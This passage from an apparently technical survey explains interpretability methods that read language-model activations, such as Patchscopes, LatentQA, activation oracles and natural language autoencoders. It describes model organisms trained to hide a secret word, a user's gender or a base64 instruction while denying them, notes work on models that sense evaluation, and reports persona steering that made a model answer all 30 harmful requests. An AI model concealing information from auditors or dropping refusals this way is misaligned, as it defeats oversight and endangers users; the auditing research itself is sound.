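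The common space doesn't extend automatically to other models. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved activations from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, they first learned an affine map between the two. With Vicuna, the larger model generally described the smaller model's activations better than the smaller model did.

### Where it breaks

The evidence is mixed on whether late activations are hard to read at an early layer. One would expect them to be, because early layers normally receive vectors that are still close to token embeddings, whereas a late activation mostly reflects the coming output. In the GPT-J experiment, almost all the cases where Patchscopes lost to the probe involved late source layers. In TextWorld, however, accuracy rose with the source layer, even though every activation was inserted at layer 3. The results may not conflict, since choosing between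 two stated options probably requires less information from the activation than naming a CEO, and Llama 2 70B is much larger than GPT-J.

The activation's length may also matter. The residual stream vector tends to grow longer with depth because each layer adds to it. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the residual stream vector, it turns that vector by about 27 degrees when its length is 2, but by only about 1 degree when its length is 50. A long activation from a late layer can therefore pass through the early layers almost unchanged. Patchscopes could correct for this through $f$, but the main experiments with both methods inserted activations at their original length, so they don't show how much length contributes to the failures.

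Inserting the activation late causes different problems. In SelfIE, accuracy was generally higher with insertion before layer 20 of the model's 80, probably because later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the position where the model writes. In Patchscopes, the model can also describe the placeholder instead of the activation. Given the activation for "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described a kind of pasta, then the hotel chain, then the celebrity over layers 1 to 6. From layer 7 onwards, it described "x" as a placeholder, because the early layers had already processed that letter and later positions could still read the resulting representations.

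The target prompt also shapes the answer. After "The largest city in x", a model tends to name a city whatever the vector contains, and after three encyclopedia-style examples, it will write a fourth. Smaller models may ignore the instructions. In the TextWorld test, Llama 2 7B answered with neither of the two options 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the 70B model. When they followed the instructions, the two models were about equally accurate.

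Even a model that follows the instructions may fall back on familiar associations. If the source text describes a blue banana, the model might read "banana" from the activation and write "yellow". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found errors of this general kind. It also notes that when models try to report concepts injected into them, the results depend on the layer and strength of the injection.

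### Reading concepts longer than one token

In Concept Lens, Gong and colleagues' own method, a model generates candidate phrases from text and a separate calculation compares each phrase with the activation, so no model has to describe the activation.

The candidates come from the top 100 tokens of a Jacobian lens or an R-lens, of which up to 60 are used as possible first tokens. The unmodified model sees the source prompt and one of these tokens, and completes the token into a phrase of up to four tokens. At most 25 phrases are kept per layer. In one example, the source prompt is a question about the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is the event horizon, but the model first has to infer that the object is a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, and the model completed it as "black hole".

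To score a candidate $C$, they need a vector for the whole phrase. They place it in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Activations in the sentence about Paris still carry traces of the concept. Averaging them, after removing what is common to all concepts, gives

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ of the fixed text, and $\mu_t$ is its average over 300 calibration words. The weights $\alpha_t$ also come from that calibration. If $v_C$ comes from a different layer than the activation, they convert it into a vector with nearly the same effect under the lens. For a given activation, they then rank candidates by

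$$\cos\big(\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Single tokens appear in the same ranking. The method needs an existing lens, but the additional calibration takes at most 0.1 GPU-hours on a 27-billion-parameter model.

The singleton-reconstruction check tests whether $v_C$ represents the phrase. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens, split each in two (such as "air" and "port"), and built a vector from the pieces. The closest of the 500 original lens directions matched the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the directions of the two pieces. This validates the vectors, but it doesn't test whether the method detects a concept that the model inferred and left unstated.

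The researchers wrote 2,400 prompts that each depend on an unstated phrase, and tested five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the phrase reached the top ten at some layer in 54.5% of cases with the R-lens and 36.6% with the Jacobian lens. The rate was 21.7% for a method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, mainly because the list contained only about a quarter of the phrases. Recognising the phrase was easier than finding it, since Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time when the researchers added it to the candidates.

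Much of this success could come from the prompt's text. Without clues from a lens, the models proposed the right phrase for 43% to 71% of prompts, and one model did better without the clues than with them. Gong and colleagues addressed this concern with the state-swap check. They paired prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts, kept the candidates and their vectors fixed, and replaced one prompt's activation with its partner's. The share of right phrases in the top ten fell from 60–87%, depending on the model, to 1–10%. So the ranking depends on the activation, but it could still reflect clues such as "gravity" and "light" more than a concept the model had inferred.

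An intervention gives some evidence against that reading. When the researchers removed one concept's vector from the model's activations and added its partner's, the partner's answer entered the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% when they added random directions. The model can evidently use these vectors in its later computation, but the edit often fails, so a correctly labeled vector can't always be used to control the model's answer.

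### The gap to trained readers

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared Patchscopes and SelfIE with readers trained to answer questions about activations. Each reader received the activation at the last token of a passage of up to 64 tokens, then answered one question about the gist and one about a detail. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows each reader's average score, from 0 to 1, at its best layer. AVPO, the paper's own trained method, first reconstructs the passage and then answers from the reconstruction.

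| Reader | Trained to read activations? | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA reader | Yes | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AVPO | Yes | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Patchscopes answered 99% of the questions on Llama, so its score reflects wrong answers, not refusals. Recovering the details of a passage from one vector is also much harder than the tasks in the 2024 papers, where the activation usually represented a single named thing. Bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although Zhao and colleagues were promoting a trained method.

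This comparison did not include Concept Lens, but Gong and colleagues compared it with Oracle Lens, a trained reader, at one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. The R-lens version found the unstated phrase in 2.8% of cases and Oracle Lens in 2.2%. That layer comes just before the range of layers where such phrases become readable, so the result is weak evidence about how well either method works.

On Llama, SelfIE, the activation oracle and the LatentQA reader all did best at layer 27, where SelfIE, which is untrained, scored 0.12 and the two trained readers scored 0.42 to 0.48. Much of what SelfIE missed was therefore probably present in the activations, though the trained readers may also have done better partly because they had learned what such passages usually contain and could guess.

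## How are models trained to answer questions about activations?

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) built a training set with known answers by giving the target model an instruction, recording its activations, and asking questions about the instruction. LatentQA is also the paper's name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Several later activation readers reuse the paper's data or extend its method.

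### Activations with known answers

A typical prompt is "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Pan and colleagues call the first sentence the control and the second the stimulus. The target model replies with something like "It be blue, matey". Without the control, the reply would be ordinary and leave little to ask about. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the target model's behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Each training example pairs the recorded activations with a question and its answer.

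In this setup, the reader could score well just by recognising words in the control, because the activation at "pirate" still contains traces of that word's embedding. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore withhold the control's activations and supply only those from the stimulus. The stimulus "What color is the sky?" doesn't mention pirates, but its activations contain information that attention has carried over from the control.

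The dataset has 16,732 examples. In 8,703 of them, the control supplies facts to look up; in 4,670, it sets a goal, such as using alliteration in the next sentence; and in 3,359, it assigns a persona. A label is correct only if the model's behaviour matches the control. The target model did not always follow its instructions, so Pan and colleagues worded some controls more forcefully and had a more capable model write some of the dialogues.

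The reader starts as a copy of the target model, which in the main experiments is Llama 3 8B. Activations from layer 15 replace the vectors at placeholder tokens at the start of the reader, and the question follows as ordinary text. LoRA training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_R(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t})$$

Here $H$ is the set of inserted activations, $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer, and $p_R$ is the probability the reader assigns to that token. Unlike the models in SelfIE and Patchscopes, which aren't trained to read activations, the reader can learn to handle a layer-15 vector inserted at its first layer.

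### What the LatentQA reader recovered

In the first test, a hidden system prompt told the target model to pretend to be a famous person or a fictional character. The model then carried out everyday instructions. The reader received only the activations from the user's messages and answered a question such as "What is the assistant's persona?" GPT-4 matched the answer to one of 25 names, none of which had appeared in the reader's training. As a baseline, GPT-4 also tried to identify the persona from the whole dialogue, including the replies.

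The reader beat this baseline by only 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list of names, but by 18.7 points on a list of only scientists. One persona's replies hinted at codebreaking, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the reader's answer correctly pointed to Shannon.

The reader had access to information that GPT-4 lacked, because the system prompt named the scientist and attention could carry that name to the positions of the user's message. The test therefore shows that a reader can recover an instruction that an auditor cannot see, but not that it can detect something the target model worked out for itself.

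Accuracy rose from 30% to 100% on the mixed list and from 12% to 92% on the scientists when the target and the reader both went from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Because both changed together, the larger targets may have had clearer activations, or the larger readers may have been better at reading them.

The task in the second test was to state facts about a named thing, such as a country's currency, given the activations from a phrase that mentions it. The figures are accuracies averaged over the first 15 layers.

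| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| The country a food comes from | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| An athlete's position | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| The company behind a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| A star's constellation | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

The comparison with Patchscopes is fair, and the average gain of 38 points is large. The comparison with probes is much weaker, because Pan and colleagues took the probe results from the Patchscopes paper, where Ghandeharioun and colleagues had fitted the probes to an older model, GPT-J. As with Patchscopes, the model reading the activations may also have supplied some of the facts from its own training.

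### Steering through the reader

A trained reader can also work in reverse. Instead of asking what an activation contains, a researcher chooses an answer and calculates how the activation would have to change to make the reader more likely to give it. This is the gradient

$$g = \nabla_H \log p_R(a \mid H, q)$$

Moving $H$ a small step along $g$ makes the chosen answer more probable. Pan and colleagues backpropagate the gradient further, into the target model's weights, so their version of steering is fine-tuning and needs no edits to activations afterwards.

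They used this to make Llama 3 8B less prone to stereotypes. The test uses pairs of sentences that are nearly identical, but one contains a stereotype. The model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 64.3% of pairs before steering and 60.9% afterwards. An unbiased model would score 50%. No other method significantly improved both this figure and the average gap in probability. However, direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, reached 61.7%, so the difference between 60.9% and 61.7% could be noise.

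Another experiment steered the model towards personas such as a rogue biologist. The model had refused all 30 harmful requests before steering, but once steered, it gave harmful answers to all of them and to 87% of 30 harmless requests.

Pan and colleagues cite the steering results as evidence that the reader's answers are not made up. The results give some support for this, because a reader that ignored the activation would provide no useful gradient. But fine-tuning can change a model in many ways at once, and successfully steering a model towards "rogue biologist" does not establish that the reader's answer about any particular activation is true.

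### From LatentQA to activation oracles

The LatentQA dataset contains only three kinds of control, all of them instructions or facts in the prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a reader that could handle questions and activations very different from those in its training. In *Activation Oracles*, they trained one on about a million examples of three tasks and called it an activation oracle.

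| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions from the LatentQA dataset, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or just after the activations |

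Context prediction needs no labels, because the answers are tokens from the text itself. The oracle had to produce up to a few dozen tokens, often from a single activation. These tokens never overlapped with the positions that the activations came from, so the oracle couldn't succeed just by reading off the current word. Half the examples came from web pages and half from chat logs.

Two-thirds of the classification examples also supply a single activation, taken from one of the last few tokens. Given activations from every token, the oracle could often recover the text and classify it. Karvonen and colleagues varied the token's position because an oracle trained on only one position failed on others.

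In all three tasks, the examples came in equal numbers from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. On classification, the oracles also did well at depths of 33% and 66%, which were not in their training data, but did much worse in the first tenth of the model. Training took little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

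### The injection rule

The oracle's prompt names the layer, lists one question mark for each activation, and ends with the question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the procedure adds an activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at each question mark:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The vector $h = (3, 4)$ has length 5, and $v = (0, 2)$ has length 2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$, and adding $h$ gives $(3, 9)$.

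If $v$ were $(0, 200)$, the result would be the same, because the rule keeps only the activation's direction and gives it the length of the vector already there. This avoids the problems that long activations may cause in Patchscopes and SelfIE, but it also means the oracle cannot detect anything that the target model encodes only in an activation's length.

Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, training made the vectors arriving at the placeholder positions up to 100,000 times longer, so they switched to addition. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles for Qwen3-8B that take an activation from layer 18 and add it without rescaling at the oracle's own layer 18, where the two vectors probably have similar lengths already.

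### Models that keep secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on three kinds of model organism that other researchers had built. Each has a secret that it uses but will not state:

- **Taboo.** Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word never appeared in their training data, so each model had to infer it from hints.
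- **User gender.** Versions of the same model answer questions in a way that assumes the user is male, or that the user is female, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- **Secret side constraint.** Llama 3.3 70B receives an extra instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It decodes and follows the instruction but doesn't reveal it.

The researchers asked each model for its secret with prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" While the model replied evasively, they collected its activations from the prompt and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma and Llama, not these fine-tuned versions.

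On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens. The oracle scored 59% on the side constraint, compared with 52% for the earlier method, and identified user gender correctly 97% of the time. Researchers had hand-tuned the earlier methods for each task, with up to four steps in each pipeline, while the oracle needed one question, chosen from two candidates using separate validation prompts.

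A method that didn't use the model's internals still did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks. It starts the user's next message with words like "The secret is..." and lets the model finish it. In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and did about as well as a specialised tool. The ICML 2026 version of *Activation Oracles* keeps the overall claim that the best oracles match or beat every kind of baseline on three of the four tasks.

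Of the three secrets, the side constraint is the least demanding test of whether a reader can find something missing from the text, because the instruction is in the prompt and the target model has to decode it to follow it. The Taboo word is only in the weights, so 21% accuracy is more impressive there. However, about four in five answers would still be wrong, and an auditor would need some way to tell which ones to believe.

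### Was it the data?

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on system prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on both plus context prediction. The mixture of all three tasks was best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and within the margin of error of the best in the other two. They then compared mixtures with and without context prediction, using 400,000 examples for each. The mixture with context prediction, which made up 60% of its examples, mostly did better, so variety helped even though it left fewer question-and-answer examples. Training on the full mixture of one million examples improved results further.

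The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked it for facts such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, and more training data made no clear difference.

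However, the choice of activations can matter as much as the training data. An oracle trained only on system prompt questions found the secret word 4.4% of the time when it received activations from every token of the Taboo prompt, but 21.6% of the time when it received only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's reply. An oracle trained on the full mixture did about as well as that with the whole prompt, and it also improved with the single token. On the other tests, using every token worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check the answers to see which choice is best, so the result with every token is probably more realistic.

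### A better recipe and a benchmark

Oracles often answer vaguely, perhaps partly because of their training questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that many answers in the LatentQA dataset are hard to retrieve from the activations supplied. An oracle that has to answer anyway learns to guess or to give a safe, general answer. The questions are also about the details of a prompt, but the researchers wanted an oracle that could explain a model's reasoning.

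They replaced the dataset with questions about Qwen3-8B's own chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but Qwen's activations on that text should plausibly contain the answer. For example, the first part might end just before Qwen abandons an approach, and the question might ask what Qwen does next.

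Three other changes were smaller. Context prediction used text that the target model had written, so that predicting what comes next depends more on what the model was about to do. The oracle received activations from layers 21 to 25 together (around 60–70% of the way through the model) instead of from one layer at a time. The injection became twice as strong, which in the earlier example would give $(3, 14)$ instead of $(3, 9)$.

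To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests scored so that guessing earns zero. Some tests reuse the Taboo models and the fictional people. In others, the oracle must predict the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or tell whether the model is about to backtrack. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. For example, "it went up again" might follow a passage about rent or one about a balloon, and an oracle that reads only the current words would give the same answers for both.

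The original recipe scored 0.244. Changing only the question set raised this to 0.310, changing only the text for context prediction raised it to 0.274, and making all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues describe the new oracle as marginally more capable but substantially easier to use, since it follows instructions better and gives more specific answers. AObench probably favours their recipe somewhat, because several of its tests concern chains of thought, which make up the new training data.

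Their work on the benchmark also explains some of the poor results others had reported. On yes-or-no questions, oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the activation. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 40% when a reply is sycophantic and 10% when it is not. It will answer "No" every time and score 50% on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83.

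*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, repeats the question with the options swapped, and compares the logits of the two words instead of relying on the word the oracle writes.

Giving the oracle more activations also helps. When it had to explain why a model was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it outscored Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Bauer and colleagues also found fewer false claims with more activations.

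### Passing the answer through sixteen concepts

An oracle gives an answer without showing what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the reader into two parts so that people can inspect what passes between them. An encoder reduces each activation to a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a copy of the target model with LoRA, answers questions from that list alone. For an activation $h$, the encoder computes

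$$\tilde{h} = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a direction that stands for one concept, and TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero. For example, with four concepts and $k = 2$, TopK turns the scores $(0.1, 2.0, -0.5, 1.2)$ into $(0, 2.0, 0, 1.2)$. The real encoder has 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 highest scores for each token. $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ turns the remaining scores back into a vector for the decoder.

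The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer and has to list ones that would be useful for many questions. Steinhardt, a co-author, explains in *scalable end to end interpretability* that an assistant trained directly to predict a model's behaviour may come to understand that model better than any person does, so the design has to make what the assistant learned available to people.

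Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, read 32 tokens, the encoder processed the activations from the last 16, and the decoder had to predict the 16 tokens that followed. During long runs, the encoder stopped listing many concepts, and nearly a third were no longer in use after 72 million tokens. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a term to the loss that pulls unused concepts towards current activations.

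They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user. On gender and age, two attributes not included in this training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activations. A version that used an ordinary sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly, which suggests that the concepts have to be learned together with the decoder. The bottleneck reduced performance on some harder tasks.

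In one example, a system message hints that the user is male, and the user asks about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder receives only the concepts from the user's question, which doesn't mention gender. The list of active concepts includes some that automatic labelling had described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person reading the list can see why these might lead the decoder to answer "male", though the labels are rough, since the model was presumably not representing anyone called Luis. The list shows what information the decoder had, but people still have to infer how the decoder used it.

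### Does a reader have to be a copy of its target?

All the trained readers above start as copies of the model they read. This seems natural, since a copy already uses the same directions for the same things. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a copy matters by training several models to describe directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. Their training data consisted of sparse autoencoder features that already had descriptions.

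For features held out of training, a language model judged how close each new description was to the existing one. Complete activations have no existing description, so a simulator model read the new description and predicted how strongly each token of a text would match the activation. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values, multiplied by 100.

| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Complete activations |
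|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| SelfIE (untrained, best of five strengths) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. The table supports a more modest reading, that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the target model, did as well as the target itself. The much larger 70B model did badly when the map from the target's vectors to its own was randomly initialised. Its score on complete activations nearly tripled when the researchers first fitted the map to convert the target's activations into the 70B model's for the same text. On complete activations, even SelfIE, which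 uses an untrained copy of the target, beat the trained outsiders.

A copy also learns from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, and Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

Two further tasks gave the same ranking. In the first, models had to predict how activation patching would change Qwen3-8B's output. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1%. In the second, they had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the gap was wider, at 83.4% against 58.1%. But the hint task involves no activations, and a copy of Qwen is likely to react to a hint much as Qwen does, so this result is weak evidence of how well models read activations.

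If a copy of the target model makes a good reader mainly because its activations are similar to the target's, any capable model should be able to act as the reader, given a good enough translation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tries this by training a small network, called an adapter, for each target model and layer. The adapter turns one activation into a series of vectors that enter the reader as if they were word embeddings. In the first stage of training, the reader's weights stay frozen while the adapter learns to make the reader reproduce the text that led to the activation. In the second stage, the adapter is trained together with a LoRA on the reader, using about 950,000 questions and answers.

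The tests used passages of up to 64 tokens and required classifications, facts and summaries. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer and can be negative for poor matches.

| Reader | Reading Qwen3 4B | Reading Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with a copy of the target | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Adapter with Qwen3 4B | (the same) | 0.369 |
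| New adapter, with a LoRA from another target | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA reader | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| SelfIE | −0.199 | −0.136 |

Qwen3 4B read Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did. In the third row, the reader was Qwen3 4B with a LoRA trained to read a different model, and only the adapter was new. Reusing the LoRA reduced performance little, if at all, which means that much of what a reader learns about answering questions carries over between targets.

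The researchers also removed the adapter's output and kept the trained LoRA. The reader still did fairly well on classification, where it could rely on the format of the questions and the usual answers, but did much worse on facts and summaries. Good classification scores are therefore weaker evidence that a reader is using the activation than good scores on facts and summaries.

The reader can also be larger than the target. With Qwen3 14B as the reader, the score for reading Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.388, slightly above Llama's score on its own activations, although a larger model may also be better at guessing. A smaller reader saves compute. For a 12-billion-parameter target, using a 4-billion-parameter reader instead of a copy of the target cut training from about 34 to 14 GPU-hours per pass through the data and changed the validation loss by only 0.059. However, every layer read needs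 its own adapter.

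## How do natural language autoencoders learn without labels?

Researchers train LatentQA readers and activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know. But nobody has a list of the plans a model has formed or what it has inferred about its user, so researchers can't write training answers about them.

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev compares the problem to translation. If a sentence translated into another language and back comes out close to the original, the intermediate version probably kept most of the meaning. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) similarly translates an activation into English and back into an activation. The original activation serves as the correct answer, so any text the target model can process provides training data.

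### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model. One becomes the activation verbalizer (AV). It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, and the activation replaces the embedding of a special token in that prompt. The AV then generates a description $z$, one token at a time.

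The method rescales each activation to a fixed length before inserting it into the verbalizer. For open models, this length is much larger than that of a normal token embedding. The usual choice is a length greater than that of about three-quarters of the target model's activations at the same layer. The paper suggests that such a long vector may pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. Long vectors may have caused trouble for Patchscopes and SelfIE, but the verbalizer can adapt to them during training. Because of this rescaling, the verbalizer, like an activation oracle, can't detect anything that the target model encodes only in an activation's length.

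The other copy becomes the activation reconstructor (AR). If the activations come from layer $\ell$, the reconstructor keeps only its first $\ell$ layers, since later ones play no part in computing a layer-$\ell$ vector. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and its own activation at the last token becomes the basis for the reconstruction. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this isn't yet the right vector, because it is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the original text. A learned affine map makes the conversion:

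$$\hat{h} = A\,h_\ell^{\mathrm{AR}}(z) + b$$

Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

### The warm start

Initializing the verbalizer and reconstructor as plain copies of the target model doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never received a vector from layer $\ell$ in place of a token embedding and writes nonsense. The reconstructor can still learn to decode this text if the text varies with the activation. In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the reconstructions improve while the text became garbled.

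Training therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a passage that breaks off at a random point and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, stops partway through the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude describes the formal historical style, predicts an account of a cabinet meeting, and ends by noting that the name has to be completed first.

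The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair typically reaches a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

NLAs do use a kind of label at first, but Claude writes these summaries from the text without receiving the activation, so they are guesses about what it might contain. They mainly give the verbalizer and the reconstructor a shared starting language, in this case readable English. Some of Claude's writing habits, such as short paragraphs with bold headings, survive the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce biases, which the team did not study carefully. They tried to limit these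 biases by using mostly ordinary text for this stage, because Claude might make assumptions about how an AI assistant thinks when summarizing chats.

### Learning from reconstruction

After the warm start, training no longer needs summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a new batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. Training then updates both models.

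The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the description as the input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is discrete tokens. A slight change to its weights changes the probability of each word, but the reconstructor receives only the words the verbalizer chose, so the error can't be backpropagated directly through the text. Chalnev tried a standard approximation that gets around this but couldn't get it to work.

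Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, with the negative error as the reward:

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Natural language autoencoders for open models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm compares several descriptions of the same activation by their reconstruction error, so nobody has to judge what the descriptions say. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.25. Training makes the second description more likely, because its error is below average, and the first less likely. The other two stay about as likely as before.

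This reward alone would still allow the wording to drift towards anything that the reconstructor can decode. To discourage this, training subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence, the measure of difference between probability distributions that the tuned lens also uses:

$$r(h, z) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\mathrm{AV}_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{AV}_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The verbalizer loses reward for writing a string of symbols that would have been very unlikely after the warm start, unless the string improves the reconstruction enough to make up for the loss. The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence in Claude's usual style incurs only a small penalty.

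The original recipe also takes the logarithm of the error before using it as a reward. Its developers added this step because Google's Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations of enormous length, which led to equally large errors. They now rescale all activations to length 1 before measuring the error, so the logarithm no longer serves that purpose. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower, but the descriptions were substantially better written at the same FVE.

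### What the reconstruction score means

FVE compares the NLA's average squared error with that of a method that ignores the activation and always guesses the mean, $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

When both vectors have length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|\hat{h}\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot \hat{h} = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

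A cosine of 0.925 therefore gives an error of $2 - 1.85 = 0.15$. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

The 0.5 in this example is the variance of the activations, which strongly affects the score. With a variance of 0.2, the same cosine of 0.925 would give an FVE of only 0.25. For vectors of length 1, the variance is $1 - \|\bar{h}\|^2$, so it is small when the activations point in similar directions. A high cosine may therefore not indicate a good reconstruction, and FVE can be hard to compare between models or layers. FVE also depends on the baseline. According to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the page for an NLA that reads a Gemma 4 model, another baseline would raise that NLA's score by about 10 percentage points for the same reconstructions.

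An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of the information in the activation. A plan for a rhyme might account for so little of the variance that leaving it out would barely lower the score.

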